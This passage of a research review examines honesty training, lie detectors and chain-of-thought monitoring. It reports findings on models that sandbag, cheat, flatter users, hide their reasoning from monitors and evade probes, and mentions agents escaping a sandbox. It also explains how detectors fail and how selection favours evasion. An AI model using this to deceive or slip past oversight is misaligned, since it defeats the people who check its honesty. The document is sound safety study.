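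Lowering the learning rate would reduce sycophancy, but the model would also learn less of everything else, which makes it a useful baseline for other methods. Filtering the data, penalising individual responses and inoculation prompting all did about as well as this baseline, reducing sycophancy only by giving up a corresponding part of the benchmark gains. (Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model is less likely to show it unasked.)

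Penalising the model's reliance on its sycophancy direction worked much better. The model kept nearly all the benchmark gains from preference training, including on mathematics, while its sycophancy stayed near its level before that training. Results were similar for OLMo models of 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers had to tune the penalty's strength, but the useful values lay between 0.1 and 1.

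The researchers then copied five consecutive layers from the penalised 7B model into the ordinarily trained one. This produced about 75% of the penalised model's reduction in sycophancy and changed the average score on six benchmarks by no more than 0.6 points. In this model, the tendency to give in was therefore largely separable from the skills those benchmarks measured.

However, the test counted any change of answer after a challenge as sycophancy, so a model that rejected valid corrections would also appear less sycophantic. Accepting valid corrections is a useful skill, particularly when a user notices a mistake during a long task. A fuller evaluation would include both correct and incorrect challenges.

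### Concealment and withheld effort

Concealment can lower scores as well as raise them. Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 problems but scores 55 because it deliberately fails 15 of those it can solve, perhaps because its prompt suggests that a high score will lead to restrictions. If training stops this behaviour, known as sandbagging, the score rises to 70 although the model has learned nothing new.

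The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against "covert actions", which include lying, withholding information, breaking rules and sandbagging. Across more than 180 test environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

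The training data included reasonable requests that the models should not refuse, to limit the loss of usefulness. The honesty gains were also hard to preserve. In one experiment, further training for performance alone made a model more deceptive again. A developer who checks honesty after the safety training and capability after the final training could therefore report good results on both, even if no single version of the model achieved both.

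The low rates may also be partly due to the models recognising that they were in a test. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the training made such remarks more explicit. When the researchers removed these remarks, covert actions became more frequent. Recognising a test could also reduce sandbagging, so a model that scores higher on a benchmark after this kind of training may not work as hard in ordinary use.

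Confession training rewards honesty only in a separate report. It does not change how the task is scored and is meant to reveal cheating. OpenAI applied it to GPT-5 Thinking in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., 2025).

The control run in the invented example would still score 99, but accurate confessions would identify 94 of its solutions as cheated. The developer could then count only the five honest ones, although that would not reveal the 58 problems the model could solve without the file. The training made confessions only modestly more honest in tests covering reward hacking, hallucination, scheming and instruction following.

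Current models' self-reports are not reliable enough for such a calculation. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of three OpenAI and two Anthropic models, all of which attempted to cheat. The models often admitted it when asked, but not consistently, and in more than half of the cases they did not acknowledge that it was wrong.

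Deception can also raise scores in dialogue. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning over whole conversations to make models less deceptive. A sales agent might close 40 deals out of 100, 15 of them by misleading the buyer, and after such training close 32, all honestly. Its score would fall by eight, although its honest sales would rise from 25 to 32. A developer needs both the total and the number of honest sales to tell whether the agent has become less persuasive or has only lost sales that depended on deception.

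### Rewarding honest conduct in general

A developer can reward honest behaviour across many kinds of tasks instead of penalising one kind of misconduct. OpenAI did this in 2026 by mixing a small amount of "beneficial trait" data into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the conversations covered fields such as healthcare, law and engineering, and the rewarded traits included truthfulness, humility about uncertainty, transparent reasoning and concern for people's well-being.

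The trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a baseline trained with the same amount of computing power. This baseline is close to the control run needed to test for an alignment tax. The evaluations covered deception, sycophancy, reward hacking, safety and health, among other subjects. However, the count doesn't measure the size of the improvements, and such evaluations don't test mathematics or programming, so the results cannot rule out losses there.

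The health results come closest to a capability gain. Training without health or science data still improved performance on health benchmarks, so medical facts in the extra data cannot explain the improvement. The model may have used its existing knowledge better, for example by checking its reasoning before giving advice. Or it may have expressed uncertainty more often, which graders of health advice can reward even when the medical content stays the same. Separate scores for medical accuracy and communication would help distinguish these explanations.

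The effect also worked in the other direction, as training only on health conversations improved results on reward hacking and deception, although those tests looked very different from the training data. Anthropic's *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (Wang et al., 2025) found something compatible, that fine-tuning on general anti-deception data was among the most effective ways to make dishonest models more honest. If honest conduct transfers this widely, a developer may need only a little honesty data, leaving most of the training for other skills.

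A model with firmer habits could be harder to direct, and so less useful. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's model followed helpful instructions as readily as before, while harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning had less effect on it. To find out whether the training weakened unrelated skills, OpenAI would need to compare models with and without it on tasks such as mathematics and programming, counting cheated solutions separately.

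## What evasion does to claims of no capability cost

A developer trains a coding assistant with a lie detector and finds that it scores 60 on a programming benchmark, the same as the control run, so the training doesn't seem to have reduced its programming ability. The model may have become honest and kept its skills. It may instead have learned to phrase its lies so that the detector misses them, and changed little otherwise. Or the penalties may have been too rare or too small to have any effect.

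The benchmark can't separate these explanations, and an unchanged score can even be evidence against the first. A model can evade the detector by changing how it reports its work, which should leave its coding score alone. Honesty is more likely to change the score, since a model that stops cheating loses the points it gained by cheating. A developer who knows that the original model cheated should therefore suspect evasion when the score stays the same.

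Evasion is a realistic possibility. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that penalising suspicious reasoning led models to conceal their reasoning. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, earlier work shows that models can learn to evade probes used directly as rewards, unless the KL penalty or the weight on the probe is high enough. The SOLiD experiments kept the detector out of the reward but still produced models that told undetected lies when the detector was weak.

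### Separating honesty from evasion

The table compares a control run with three possible results of training against a detector. The numbers are invented.

| | Control run | Honest | Evasive | Signal too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Responses flagged by the training detector | 20% | 2% | 2% | 19% |
| Responses an independent judge calls deceptive | 25% | 4% | 24% | 25% |
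| Responses flagged by a held-out detector | 21% | 4% | 20% | 21% |

If the training detector flags about as many responses as in the control run, the signal probably had little effect. If it flags far fewer, the developer needs the other two measurements to find out whether the lies stopped or only became harder to detect. Often, some lies will have stopped and others will have become harder to detect.

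An independent judge decides, without using the training detector, whether a response is deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify their models' responses to test prompts. GPT-4o was likely to be right because they considered only deception that a reader could detect from the conversation. A judge has less evidence when a model denies having held back on a test.

Judges also make mistakes when they have the facts. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled responses from eight model families and looked for cases where a model under pressure contradicted what it had said in a neutral setting. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about the correct answers, about 25% changed. Most of the changes were in tests of flattery, where some of the apparent lies were probably random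 variation.

Such errors make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest responses as lies. If training reduces lying from 25% of responses to 5%, the measured deception rate falls from 27.5% to 13.5%. A model that never lied would still have a measured rate of 10%, which a developer could mistake for leftover evasion.

A held-out detector, which the developer uses to check the trained model but not to train it, can help with lies that can't be identified from the text. It needs to differ from the training detector in more than its weights. When Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained their probe on the activations of the trained models, the rate of undetected deception stayed the same within the variation between runs, so a new probe of the same kind was no better at catching the remaining lies.

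A held-out detector can also fail because it was not trained on the kind of lie that the model tells. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect lies, which raised their AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training. Their AUROC on other kinds was only 0.70–0.75, and more varied training data did not help. Detectors trained on other lies almost never detected sandbagging. Larger models that were simply asked whether a transcript contained a lie often did better, and Qwen3-235B reached 0.98–0.99. A capable general model may therefore be a better check than a specialised detector, at least when the evidence is in the transcript.

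The control run is as important for the detectors as for the benchmark. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested probes that detect sandbagging from a model's text. The probes caught 89% of cases when the evaluation mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. Training changes how a model writes, so a detector with this flaw could register a change in style as a change in honesty. Scoring the control run with the same detector reveals some of these errors, though the penalties for lying may have changed the model's style in ways that ordinary training did not.

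The claim about capability also depends on the choice of control. Suppose the developer sets a strong KL penalty to prevent evasion, and the trained model scores 56. A control run with the same penalty also scores 56, so the detector's verdict seems not to have lowered the score. But without the detector the developer would have used a weaker penalty, and a control run with that penalty scores 60. Compared with this second control, the only one that shows a difference, training safely with the detector lowered the score by four points.

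### When a signal looks too weak to matter

OpenAI had to choose between explanations like these in 2026, after a new automated system found that graders had been reading models' chains of thought during training. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the affected models, which include GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company has a policy against this kind of grading because a model rewarded for good-looking reasoning may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

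According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant as a comparison, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer considered the evidence strong enough to remove about 80% of the added concern about deploying these models.

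The remaining concern was that the training could have had a small but important effect. Suppose that a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected training episodes, and the grader lowers its reward only in those. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes, so it would penalize about 15 episodes in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals without any change in its monitorability score. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed concerning remarks like these.

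Fifteen in a million can still amount to many tokens because frontier training runs are so large. The reviewer guesses that this one might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the graders' access to the reasoning changed 1% of their scores, which the measurements could not rule out, the pressure would have applied to as many as 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI exposed models to this kind of pressure in experiments, nearly all of which had more affected samples than any released model. The properties of the reasoning that it measured did not change substantially. The reviewer accepts this result for those properties but expects others, such as rare mentions of misaligned goals, to change at different speeds.

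A developer who uses a lie detector sparingly has the same problem. A light penalty may train the model to hide a rare lie from the detector without changing its benchmark score.

### What lie detectors can certify

A held-out detector is useful only if it still works on the model that training produces. The June 2026 study by Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this with four detectors. Two were the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the new "did you lie?" probe, and the third was the judge that reads the chain of thought. The fourth classifies the model's answer by following it with 50 unrelated yes/no questions and using the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no".

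On prompted lies, detectors tended to be more accurate on more capable models. The rank correlation between detector accuracy and model capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, across models from two billion to one trillion parameters. This is encouraging, because more capable models' lies might have been harder to detect.

The detectors did much worse on the 13 models with hidden beliefs. The table gives median balanced accuracy and the reported AUROC values.

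| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe's verdicts were close to chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 means that its scores still partly separated lies from honest replies. The researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of a model's replies to ordinary instructions, and that threshold was wrong for these lies. A developer could choose a better one using labelled lies from the trained model, but anyone who had those would already know that the model lies.

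The researchers trained the detectors separately for each model, so outdated probes don't explain the drop. The "did you lie?" probe also reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on a model prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made that probe worse, even though nobody had trained the models against a detector. Training against one could make detection harder still, but the study did not test this.

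These results are more informative than most because the researchers checked that the models held the beliefs they denied. For example, they asked a model trained to believe that the user is female to translate a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.5 27B used the hidden belief in 60% of such tests, and the models based on Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 78%. The models that hid their mathematical ability reasoned about hiding it on 94% of unfamiliar mathematics questions.

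Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of models trained for similar research and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They also found that an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B model, which nobody had trained to misbehave, confessed to hidden goals or similar misconduct on 17–27% of questions. A detector that relies on asking the model about its own lies could therefore produce many false positives on such a model.

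Verifying beliefs also limits what the study can prove. The researchers could include a lie only if they could find the model's hidden belief, in this case in its chain of thought. The test therefore omits the lies that would be hardest to detect, those by a model that never reveals its belief. Selecting lies this way favours the judge that reads the chain of thought, so the table leaves that judge out.

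Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for a lie detector. As one of several auditing tools, it needs only moderate accuracy and can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. To certify that a model is honest, it would have to support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has goal G". They conclude that current methods are far from supporting such claims.

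A calculation shows how far. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the model is lying about a hidden goal. Let $m$ be the probability that the detector passes a lie and $h$ the probability that it passes an honest denial. If the model denies having the goal and the detector passes the denial, the probability that the model is lying becomes

$P(\text{lie} \mid \text{pass}) = \dfrac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)\,h}$

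A detector that catches 40% of lies and passes 90% of honest denials has a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the same as the "did you lie?" probe. If $p$ is 20%, a pass lowers it to about 14%. Ten passes would lower it to 0.4% if the detector's errors were independent. But if the detector misses the first lie because of how the model represents its goal, it will probably miss the other nine too.

The same reasoning applies to claims that honesty training doesn't reduce capabilities. The developer needs to know both that the capability score stayed the same and that the model became honest. Honesty is much harder to establish, and passing a current probe adds little evidence of it.

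### What training takes away from a detector

A detector's verdict also becomes weaker evidence once a developer has trained a model against the detector. Suppose a good detector catches 90% of lies and passes 95% of honest denials. With $p$ at 20%, a pass lowers the probability of a lie to 2.6%. If training then teaches dishonest models to pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 19%. The verdict is then nearly worthless as evidence, even if the model in question is honest.

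No capability benchmark measures this indirect loss. The developer must either get replacement evidence, such as a new detector with its own labelled examples or a longer human audit, or forgo the training signal and any gains in honesty or accuracy from it. The detectors that work best are the most tempting to train on, but also the most valuable to hold back from training.

A held-out detector can become less useful as a test even if its scores never enter the reward. Suppose that a dishonest model has a 10% chance of passing the detector, and the developer discards each model that fails and trains another. After ten dishonest models, the chance that at least one has passed is about 65%. If one does pass, the developer has selected a model for evading the detector without training on its scores. To prevent this, the developer can limit how many times it consults a detector, or use a different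 one for the final decision.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a different safeguard. A company that trains a model on interpretability signals would evaluate the version from before that training, trust the new version no more than the old one, and keep the old one equally available to the public. The detectors would remain informative about the version the company evaluates. But evaluating the old version can't reveal a problem that the later training introduced, and the company would have to keep offering a model it had tried to improve on.

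### What the laboratories do

Chain-of-thought monitoring is the clearest example of a detector kept out of training. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning may be fragile, and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it. One response is OpenAI's policy against grading that reasoning, which gives up a potentially useful reward signal so that the reasoning remains a more reliable guide to what the model is doing.

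OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines also recommend tuning graders to penalise models that try to exploit their test environments. A model can therefore lose reward for cheating, but not for writing in its reasoning that it intends to cheat.

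Accidents show that such a policy is hard to follow. OpenAI's accidental grading affected several released models, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar errors at Anthropic. One of these errors, which Anthropic did not notice for a long time, exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

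Hiding a model's reasoning from graders may not be enough to protect it. Redwood Research points out that rewarding outputs can also change the reasoning behind them, and that a new model may inherit uninformative reasoning if it is trained on an older model's outputs. The reviewer thinks these effects could matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

OpenAI also uses activation probes as monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes check a model's activations for suspicious patterns. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can review the full transcript before a person gets involved. When OpenAI replayed activity from the July attack on Hugging Face, in which its agents had escaped their sandbox, the system raised an alert about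 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used for the inference it covers. This is an alignment tax in money and time, and it does not affect the model's skills. Monitoring can still put some indirect pressure on the probes if the team changes the training whenever the probes raise an alert.

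OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment, so a loss of monitorability could show up even if benchmark scores stayed the same. OpenAI has also agreed to outside assessments, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement provides less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised.

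### Should developers train on detectors at all?

In the best-known case against such training, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect. In 2025 Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they need the tools that examine its methods to detect misbehavior.

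Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), quotes both arguments and agrees with them for ordinary language models. He defends the method for a different kind of system, modelled on the human brain. People can feel rewarded by the belief that a distant friend is happy, so the brain's reward signal seems to depend on its internal beliefs. In Byrnes's account, the reward changes what a person wants, while beliefs change through a separate process that improves predictions. The reward therefore has no direct way to distort the beliefs it depends on.

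Byrnes later added the correction that if such a system happened to form a plan to deceive without triggering the detector, the reward would still make it more likely to repeat that plan. He still thinks this design is less obviously doomed than training an ordinary language model against a detector, because the reward could not directly create the plan. But language models don't store beliefs and desires in separate parts that developers could train separately. Running probes on a frozen copy of the original model, as Prasad and colleagues did, offers part of the same protection, though the model being trained can still happen upon wording that fools the probes.

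Neel Nanda, who worked with Wong and Engels on monitor penalties, argues more broadly for research into training on model internals in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*. All training optimises a proxy for what the developer wants, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept behaviour as a proxy but forbid activations. Using internals might also make some goals easier to specify, such as doing the right thing for the right reasons. He does not claim to know whether using these methods in frontier models would be good for safety.

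A critic replied to Nanda that interpretability has to remain a held-out test of whether a model is aligned. Nanda regards this as the strongest concern, but he doubts that interpretability is good enough to serve as that test, and writes that he doesn't trust any lie detector. The AI Security Institute's results support his doubt, but they also weaken the case for training on current detectors, because a detector that misses many lies gives the model many ways to evade it.

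The two sides also disagree about whether training against one probe would make other probes fail. Nanda expects that developers who train against a frozen probe can probably train a new one that works afterwards. He worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, which may produce a model whose representations no probe can read easily. The critic expects a model trained by reinforcement learning against one probe to learn concealment that also works against others. Nanda replied that a reward model with a linear output layer is much like a probe, and that developers have used such models without any obvious harm to interpretability. In the cheating experiments by Fel and colleagues, the probe stayed largely reliable when its score was used only as a number in the reward. This supports Nanda's view, but the experiments did not test lies.

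Goodfire's *Intentional design* argues for a more ambitious approach, in which developers find out what a model is learning and use that knowledge to guide its training. Goodfire says it doesn't want to hard-wire human preconceptions into the model. But developers can steer only what they have interpreted correctly. If they don't understand part of what the model learns, the pressure to deceive may move there.

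Nanda suggests that evasion depends on how else the model could earn its reward, because training tends to take the easiest path. The probe has to be very robust if evading it is the only way to succeed at a task, but if the model can also succeed honestly, the probe only has to make evasion harder than that. This may be why the penalty worked on the Countdown puzzles, which the model could learn to solve honestly. The model has no honest way to succeed at tasks beyond its ability, so developers should check for evasion most carefully on the problems it still fails.

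## Does this line of work help safety more than capabilities?

In *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) recommended research on honest AI partly because they expected it to make models safer while adding little to general capability. They split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. Improving accuracy improves general capability, so they left it out and defined honest AI as work on models that output only what they believe.

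This claim is about a whole field of research, so it is harder to test than the effect of one training run. Whether it is true depends on what developers do with the results and what they would have done without them.

### Reasons to expect little spillover

Outside fiction, games and negotiation, a model rarely needs to lie to do its work. Translating a contract or sorting a list doesn't involve deceiving the user, so a developer should be able to train a model not to lie without making it less capable. Some evidence supports this. Fine-tuning on small amounts of misaligned data made models much less honest while most of their capability scores held steady, and Fel and colleagues reduced sycophancy without losing benchmark gains.

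The argument applies to lying as a behaviour, but it is weaker for a model's internal representation of deception. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI, the research organisation behind SOLiD, says that suppressing existing representations tends to hurt capabilities. It gives this as a reason why probes may be hard for models to evade in ordinary reinforcement learning.

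Training with a lie detector teaches a model few new facts, since a perfect detector would ignore honest mistakes. Real detectors may flag some of these mistakes, which weakens the argument.

Woodside and Hendrycks themselves describe a way that lie detection could improve capabilities. It could uncover knowledge that a model has but doesn't use, and developers could then get more advanced behaviour from the model.

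The last argument is that expert labels are expensive, and a label that records only whether a reply was a lie contains almost no information about how to write better code. But if the trusted labeller also grades quality, some of the labels will improve the model's skills. This argument is based on how the method works, and testing it would require records of how developers spend their labelling budgets.

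### How honesty research could advance capabilities

An AI legal assistant that invents one citation in ten saves little time, because a lawyer has to check them all. If it invents one in a thousand, the lawyer might check only the important ones. The product becomes more valuable even if the model can't solve any harder problems. The experiments with hallucination probes and rewards for abstention show that training can reduce errors, but people still disagree about how much this is worth to customers.

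This work could improve capabilities more directly by supplying rewards for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can easily check the answer, as in code and mathematics. Prasad and colleagues want to extend it to "open-ended" tasks, which have many acceptable answers and no easy automatic check. They propose using probes to provide the rewards, as they did for hallucinations. They expect this to need relatively few labels, since a model can track a concept internally even when it can't describe it accurately.

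The probes in the hallucination experiment cost about one-ninetieth as much per reward as the outside grader, so using them could save a lot. Prasad and colleagues present the method as a way to design models with "desirable capabilities", so they regard the capability gain as intended.

The evidence covers one task and one 12-billion-parameter model. It does not establish that a probe could reward good research plans or business decisions, where the expensive grader may itself be unreliable. But if the method generalises, it could affect capabilities much more than removing some hallucinations would. Work on lie detectors could contribute to that effect even if the detectors never flag an honest mistake, because researchers could reuse what they learn about making probes robust as rewards.

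Penalising cheating also helps both safety and capabilities. Nanda counts preventing reward hacking as both kinds of work. The Countdown experiments suggest why, since penalised models solved more puzzles honestly.

Trust in lie detectors could also speed the deployment of more capable models. FAR.AI argues that reliable lie detection would let developers find alignment failures in testing, change the training and try again, where they might otherwise get only one chance. That would be valuable for safety, but faster deployment could be harmful if developers trust the detector too much. This is a realistic worry because the detectors that Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. No one has yet measured how much a lie detector changes a release date.

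The same disagreement exists about interpretability in general. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* argues that understanding models makes them easier to use and improve, so it can speed up capabilities as well. *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* replies that interpretability tools help alignment much more than capabilities if people use them correctly, but accepts that this isn't true of every tool.

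Investors evidently see commercial value in the field. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion and announced a programme for shaping what models learn in training. The valuation is weak evidence about whether this work spills over into capabilities, because Goodfire also sells scientific work and investors can be wrong.

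### Do safety scores just track capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, put the benchmarks on a common scale and found the single direction along which the models differed most. This direction accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position along it as its capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark. This correlation compares rankings, and is 100% if two tests rank the models in the same order and −100% if they rank them in opposite orders.

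| Benchmark | What earns a higher score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

TruthfulQA ranked the models much as another capability benchmark would. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and TruthfulQA's correlation with capability was still 69.7% among base models, which have had no training as assistants. TruthfulQA also correlated at 83.1% with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a better TruthfulQA score and call it progress on honesty.

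These results fit the distinction Woodside and Hendrycks had drawn, since the truthfulness benchmark correlated with capability and the sycophancy benchmark didn't. Hendrycks is an author of both papers. Neither benchmark measures lying directly, though.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples has a prompt that pressures the model to say something false, for example by giving it the role of a company's spokesperson. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, to establish what the model believes. The test counts a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model expressed consistently. The accuracy score compares that belief with the truth.

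Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with training compute (a correlation of 87.3%), while honesty tended to fall (−59.9%). Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. None of the leading models in the main comparison was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time.

The scoring may explain some of the negative correlation. Under MASK's rules, a model can't lie about a question unless it shows a consistent belief about it, and larger models show consistent beliefs more often. Suppose two models each lie on 40% of the questions where they have a belief, but the smaller one has beliefs on 50% of the questions and the larger one on 90%. Their overall lying rates would be 20% and 36%, so the larger model would look less honest even though both lie equally often when they have a belief.

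### From many models to one intervention

If training with a lie detector raises a model's TruthfulQA score by five points, a developer can't tell from the 81.2% correlation whether the model also became more capable. High-scoring and low-scoring models differ in size, data and training methods, whereas the detector changes one part of one model's training. The model might gain those points by stating answers it used to withhold.

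*Safetywashing* found a 95.5% correlation across language models between accuracy and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's stated probabilities (lower is better). This makes the Brier score a poor way to compare calibration between models, but it can still show whether a single model's calibration improved if its accuracy stayed the same.

The arithmetic shows why. For yes/no judgements of whether an answer is right, the score is the sum of a calibration error and a term that depends on accuracy. Take a model that is always 80% confident and is right 60% of the time:

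$(0.6 - 0.8)^2 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28$

If the first model's confidence drops to 60%, matching its accuracy, the first term disappears and the score improves to 0.24. A second model that is 95% confident and right 75% of the time is overconfident by 20 points, as the first model was originally. Yet it scores about 0.23, which is better than the first model's score after perfect calibration. Lowering the first model's confidence therefore improves its score, but the difference in score between the two models mostly reflects accuracy.

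Correlations can also disappear when researchers account for differences between groups. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where general knowledge scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.47. After the researchers subtracted the averages for each model and each language, the correlation was −0.03. The original correlation therefore mostly reflected differences between models and between languages. It gave almost no indication of how improving one model's knowledge of one language would affect its safety.

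MASK's negative correlation also doesn't mean that making a model more honest would make it less capable, and a correlation of zero would not prove that honesty training has no effect on capability. MASK also tested two interventions. A system prompt asking for honesty raised the honesty score by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B and 8.8% for Llama-2-13B. Training the models so that their activations resembled those under honest prompts raised it by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. These scores don't show whether either intervention reduced capability.

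What a correlation across models can show is whether a problem tends to shrink as developers build more capable models in the usual way. On this question, later work gives a less uniform answer than MASK does:

- *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what agents tend to do in risky situations, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality.
- Hopkins and colleagues found in August 2026 that larger models generally lied less, with exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B lied in 41.7% of cases and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 25.6%. For false explanations of a model's own reasoning, lying rose from 51% to 78% as models grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters.
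- *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks for the same concept ranked models consistently, but safety benchmarks for the same concept did not. The paper cautions that this needn't mean the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a concept such as honesty may have several dimensions.

The results may therefore depend on which honesty test researchers choose, and may also depend on which models they include. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, which asks a model to identify unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated with MMLU at 0.71, but specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly passes, correlated at only 0.16. The correlation for specificity had been 0.85 on the first nine models in the audit. The *Safetywashing* and MASK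 correlations come from 26 and 27 models, many from the same few families, so their exact values also deserve some caution.

### What developers would do anyway

Developers have strong commercial reasons to reduce hallucinations, and OpenAI and others are already working on it. If a safety researcher publishes a method in July 2027 that a developer would have found in January 2028, the benefit is six months of fewer errors. There is almost no benefit if the developer was about to find the method anyway.

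People sometimes use this argument to defend safety research against the charge of speeding up capabilities, but it also reduces the safety benefit by the same six months. A researcher who dismisses the capability gain as inevitable therefore can't claim full credit for making models more truthful.

Safety researchers contribute more when they work on problems that developers have less reason to fix. *Safetywashing* recommends that they focus on problems that scaling is unlikely to solve. By that standard, the case for working on common misconceptions is weak, and the case for working on lies told under pressure is stronger. MASK found no sign that scaling reduced such lies, although mixed results since then make this less certain.

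Commercial pressure may even favour some dishonesty. Woodside and Hendrycks mention the criticism that a completely honest model could be unpleasant, and so economically unattractive. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, participants raised the same problem when they asked how willing laboratories are to deploy models that never lie, since this might make the model's personality worse. If laboratories aren't very willing, they won't develop such honesty on their own, and they may not use it even if someone else develops it.

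Safety researchers can also provide evidence about when detectors fail, which a product team might not do. UK AISI's *Interpretability* agenda includes the question of how researchers could argue that lie detection developed on current models will work on future ones. A company that wants fewer complaints about wrong answers can often manage without answering that question. It can also count complaints without finding out whether the remaining lies have become harder to detect.

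A commenter on Nanda's post argues that laboratories will use any technique that helps with capabilities or deployment unless someone has shown that it teaches models to hide misbehaviour. The commenter thinks this burden of proof is backwards. If laboratories do behave this way, a study that demonstrates evasion could change what they do while giving them little new capability. Nanda agrees that researchers should investigate this, but thinks they would also have to show that the interpretability tool was useful before training broke it.

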